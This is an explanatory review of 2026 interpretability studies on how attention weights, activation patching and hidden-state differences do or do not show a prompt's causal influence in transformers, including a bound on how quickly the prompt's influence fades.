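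### Influence where there is little attention

Contribution weights describe a single layer. To find out whether a token affects the final output, researchers have to change something and follow the effect through the rest of the network.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) measures causal influence in a two-layer transformer that sorts elliptic curves, a type of equation from number theory, into two classes. The model receives 128 numbers for each curve, $a_1$ to $a_{128}$, and classifies about 99% of curves correctly. Konda used activation patching, which runs the model on two curves from different classes and replaces the hidden state at one position in one run with the corresponding hidden state from the other. The effect of a position is the fraction of the gap between the two outputs that the replacement closes, averaged over 200 pairs.

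| Input | Attention weight in one head | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| $a_{31}$ | below 0.01 | 0.034 |
| $a_{13}$ | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| $a_7$ | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| $a_{11}$ | 0.101 | below 0.01 |

The most influential input gets almost no attention from this head, and the most attended one isn't among the ten most influential. The attention figures cover only one of the four heads in the first layer, so $a_{31}$ could reach the output through another. The effects are small, with the largest closing 3.4% of the gap. Attention does match influence in the general pattern, since the model attends mainly to prime-numbered positions and seven of the ten most influential positions are prime.

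The layers where a token receives the most attention may not be the layers where it matters. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, trained a single artificial input vector to make a frozen model reproduce a whole passage. In some layers, this vector received 20–60% of the attention. Placing it before ordinary questions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, from 61.9% to about 41%, even though the original text was still there.

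An obvious explanation would be that the vector draws attention away from the text. To check, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to it in selected layers:

- Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy, although later layers could still attend to the vector.
- Blocking it from the last layer backwards barely helped until the blocking reached the early layers.
- Blocking it in any one of the late layers, where it received the most attention, made almost no difference.

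The damage therefore came from the early layers. Blocking attention to the vector in the late layers comes too late, because the other tokens' hidden states already carry its effect. The researchers found the same pattern in two smaller models from other families.

Changes in attention can be misleading in the same way. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The layers whose attention distributions changed most during training did not have the most components that mattered for the task.

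### Two kinds of added context

A context that receives little attention in the final layer can be just as necessary as one that receives nearly all of it. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's Gemma 2 2B to label offensive comments without changing the model. They used prompt tuning, which trains extra vectors that enter only at the input, and prefix tuning, which trains extra keys and values for every layer.

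| Added context | Share of attention | Effect of masking it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | Peaks at 25.2% in layer 7, then falls to 2.1% in the final layer | Gain disappears |
| Prefix tuning, 500 vectors per layer | Rises from 52.3% to 94.0% | Gain disappears |

In the final layer, the prefix gets about 45 times as much attention as the tuned prompt, yet removing either one eliminates the model's improvement. This is probably because the tuned prompt affects the comment's hidden states in early layers, and later layers use those states. The prefix stays directly available in every layer. The two contexts differ in length and come from different training runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the attention gap is due to the method.

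The study also used an automatic search to write a better instruction in plain text. The model attended mainly to the instruction's opening task statement and its closing rule about the answer's format, and much less to the long list of criteria between them. About 85% of the improvement in score disappeared when the researchers stopped requiring the labels in the prescribed order, so most of the gain came from following the format. In this case, the model did attend heavily to the rule behind most of the gain.

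### The trace of a prompt in hidden states

Another way to study how long a prompt matters is to compare the model's hidden states under two different prompts, without using attention weights. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measures how the difference shrinks as the text grows. (The title refers to a result in physics that a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter it formed from.)

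Xiang follows both prompts with the same human-written text, so any difference in the hidden state at a given position must come from the prompts. If the model wrote its own text after each prompt, the texts would differ, and the hidden states would differ too, even if the model no longer used the prompts. Xiang averages the difference over eight continuations to isolate the part that doesn't depend on the text.

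The experiments used 100 pairs of prompts for each of four kinds of difference: one changed word, a paraphrase, a French translation and two unrelated sentences. The models came from the open Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had up to 1.5 billion parameters. In all of them, the difference fell approximately as a power of the number of tokens since the prompt:

$$\text{difference} \propto t^{-\alpha} .$$

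This $\alpha$ is an exponent, not an attention weight. With an exponent of 0.6, each doubling of the text reduces the difference by about a third, so the difference at 1,024 tokens is 8% of the difference at 16 tokens. With an exponent of 1, the rate of dilution under even attention, it would be 1.6%.

The table gives the exponents for the smallest Pythia model, which has 160 million parameters, averaged over the four kinds of prompt pair.

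| Layer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Beyond the first layers, the exponents of trained models were mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. Training made the prompt's influence fade faster, which is surprising because an untrained model has not learned what to keep or discard. The size of the difference between prompts hardly affected the rate. In layer 11 of the trained model, the exponent was 0.69 for one changed word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. Differences between paraphrases faded more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59.

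### Direct reading and relay

Xiang splits the output of each attention layer into two parts: the direct path, in which a token attends to the prompt itself, and relay, in which the prompt affects the token indirectly through the hidden states of other later tokens. The first layer has only the direct path, because the later tokens start with identical vectors under both prompts.

In the untrained 160-million-parameter model, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the squared difference late in the text, depending on the layer, and it hardly faded in the deeper layers. This is why untrained models retain the prompt for so long. Between training steps 128 and 512, relay began to lose some of the difference, and the difference faded faster. The first token still received at most 0.3% of the attention at that point, so attention sinks can't have started the forgetting.

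After training, relay accounted for about half of the late difference. The direct and relay parts also partly cancelled each other. In layer 11, the direct part had an exponent of 0.41 and the relay part 0.23, but their sum faded faster than either, with an exponent of about 0.63. Measuring only one part would therefore give the wrong rate.

Attention to the prompt predicted the measured exponents only in a short stretch of training, around steps 512 to 1,000. Before that, attention to the prompt didn't measure information that travelled by relay. Afterwards, much of the attention went to sinks within the prompt, which carried nothing specific to that prompt. Weighting attention by the value vectors didn't solve the problem.

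### Restoring attention to the prompt

To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang raised the attention scores of prompt tokens by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the text length. At full strength, this would exactly cancel dilution in a head with even attention. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. The table shows layer 11 of the trained 160-million-parameter model. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the text.

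| Strength of boost | Exponent, prompt boosted | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the forgetting much more than the placebo did, so disturbing the model doesn't explain the whole effect. The placebo also slowed the forgetting somewhat, probably because the tokens it boosted came right after the prompt and already carried information from it.

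More attention to the prompt also changed what models wrote. When Xiang told a small Qwen model to answer only in French, 31% of its 2,048-token outputs were entirely in French without a boost and 94% with a boost of 0.5. As a side effect, measured in a larger Qwen model, the second half of an output more often discussed the instruction itself (56–69% of outputs, up from 19%). In conversations, a boost that grew with the text did no better than a constant one of the same average strength, so cancelling dilution precisely doesn't seem to matter.

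### The theorem and its limits

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the difference between hidden states. Let $D_l(i)$ be the difference after layer $l$ at the $i$-th token after the prompt, let $\bar{D}_l(i)$ be its average over the first $i$ tokens after the prompt, and let $P$ be the length of the longer prompt. Then

$$D_l(i) \le a\, D_{l-1}(i) + b\, \bar{D}_{l-1}(i) + c\, \frac{P}{i} ,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the model. The first term is the difference that the token already had in the layer below. The second is relay, an average over the tokens since the prompt. The third is direct reading, which shrinks through dilution.

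Before the first layer the difference is zero, so after it the limit is proportional to $P/i$. In the second layer, relay averages $P/j$ over all positions up to $i$, which gives roughly $P \ln i / i$. Each further layer can add another logarithm. For a model with $L$ layers, the result is

$$D_L(t) \le C\, \frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t} .$$

For a fixed text, the prompt's effect on the next-word probabilities must therefore eventually vanish.

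"Eventually" can mean after an extremely large number of tokens. In a 12-layer model after 1,000 tokens, the factor $(L + \ln t)^{L-1}$ alone is about $10^{14}$. The constant $C$ can grow exponentially with depth and also depends on the gap between a head's highest and lowest attention scores, as does the limit on softmax weights that Veličković and colleagues proved. Given the gaps Xiang measured in the trained 160-million-parameter model, the bound is not useful for a 28-token prompt until well past several hundred million tokens. It therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7.

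The proof also assumes that the vectors entering the normalisation steps never get too close to zero. Xiang checked this on the measured texts but didn't prove it in general. The proof doesn't cover layers with a limited attention window or models that scale their attention scores with text length.

Most importantly, the theorem compares two prompts followed by the same text, whereas in ordinary use the prompt also affects what the model writes. Xiang let two small models write freely and trained a classifier to tell from a short stretch of text which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it still identified the prompt's language with accuracies of 0.81 and 0.84 in the two models, where guessing gives 0.5. The language persisted because each new sentence continued text already in that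 language. The test used only three sets of prompts.

### From hidden states to the output

A difference in hidden states shows that the model processes two prompts differently, but not that it uses the difference. Aleksandrov and colleagues demonstrated this with a placebo, padding as long as a real prompt. The padding made the model worse at labelling comments, yet it shifted the hidden states in much the same pattern as the useful prompts did. In layer 6, for example, the average shift over all comments accounted for 95% of the squared change with padding and 96–98% with the useful prompts.

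Adding that average shift to the hidden states of the unadapted model recovered about 2% of the gain from prefix tuning, no more than adding a random vector of the same length. When the researchers instead transferred the exact difference for each comment between two adapted versions of the model, they closed 83–92% of the gap in next-word probabilities. The part of the change that affected the output therefore varied from comment to comment.

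A more direct approach is to measure the output probabilities. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, took a text that a model had already generated and recalculated its probability under different prompts. According to Xiang, they found that the prompt's influence fades as more text accumulates. They used probabilities because a model's answers to questions about language can differ systematically from the probabilities it assigns.

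Suppose a word has a probability of 0.30 after one prompt and 0.10 after another. The difference in log probability is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. If a later word has probabilities of 0.52 and 0.50, the difference is only 0.04, so the change of prompt hardly affects that word's probability.

Rescoring measures only the influence the prompt still has when the preceding text is held fixed. After a model has written three paragraphs in French, the instruction to write in French may hardly change the next word's probability, because the paragraphs already make French likely. The instruction still determined the language of the whole answer. A low score late in a text therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has stopped following the prompt, since the earlier text may already reflect it.

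### What interventions can get wrong

Interventions are better evidence of causal influence than attention weights, but they can understate a token's importance if something else compensates for its removal. This can happen within a single head. Suppose two tokens both have the value vector (1, 0) and a weight of 0.4, and a third has the value vector (0, 1) and a weight of 0.2. The output is (0.8, 0.2). Blocking one of the two identical tokens before the softmax increases the other weights and changes the output to (0.67, 0.33), a shift of 0.19. Setting the same token's weight to zero after the softmax gives (0.4, 0.2), a shift of 0.40, so the token appears about half as important under the first method as under the second.

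Later layers can also compensate by getting the same information from another token. A small effect from blocking one token therefore shows that the model can produce a similar output without it, but the model may still have used that token in the normal run.

Interventions can also overstate importance, because they put the model into states that never occur in normal use. When Xiang adjusted the boost separately for each head, the forgetting stopped entirely, but perplexity rose by at least 140%, so the altered model may not work the same way as the original.

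Konda's patching has a similar problem, because the numbers that describe an elliptic curve depend on one another. For example, $a_{62}$ always equals $a_2$ times $a_{31}$. Replacing only $a_{31}$ produces a sequence that generally belongs to no curve, and it leaves traces of the old value in $a_{62}$, $a_{93}$ and $a_{124}$. $a_{11}$ has nine such products, which could make patching it less effective. This can't fully explain the small effect of patching $a_{11}$, since $a_{13}$ has eight and is the second most influential input.

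The choice of replacement also matters. The fine-tuning study by Li and colleagues compares normal inputs with corrupted ones, in which a mask token replaces the words that express a sentiment or the answer to a question. For translation, the mask token replaces the entire English sentence, a much more drastic change. Other replacement tokens gave rankings of the model's connections that correlated with the original ranking at 0.71 to 0.72, so the rankings are clearly related, but their details depend on the token.

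That study also estimates most effects instead of measuring them, by multiplying the change in a component's input by a gradient. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes roughly linearly with that input. As a check, the researchers replaced the selected connections with their values from the corrupted input. This reduced performance much more than replacing the same number of random connections, so the selected connections matter, but the check doesn't confirm how they were ranked.
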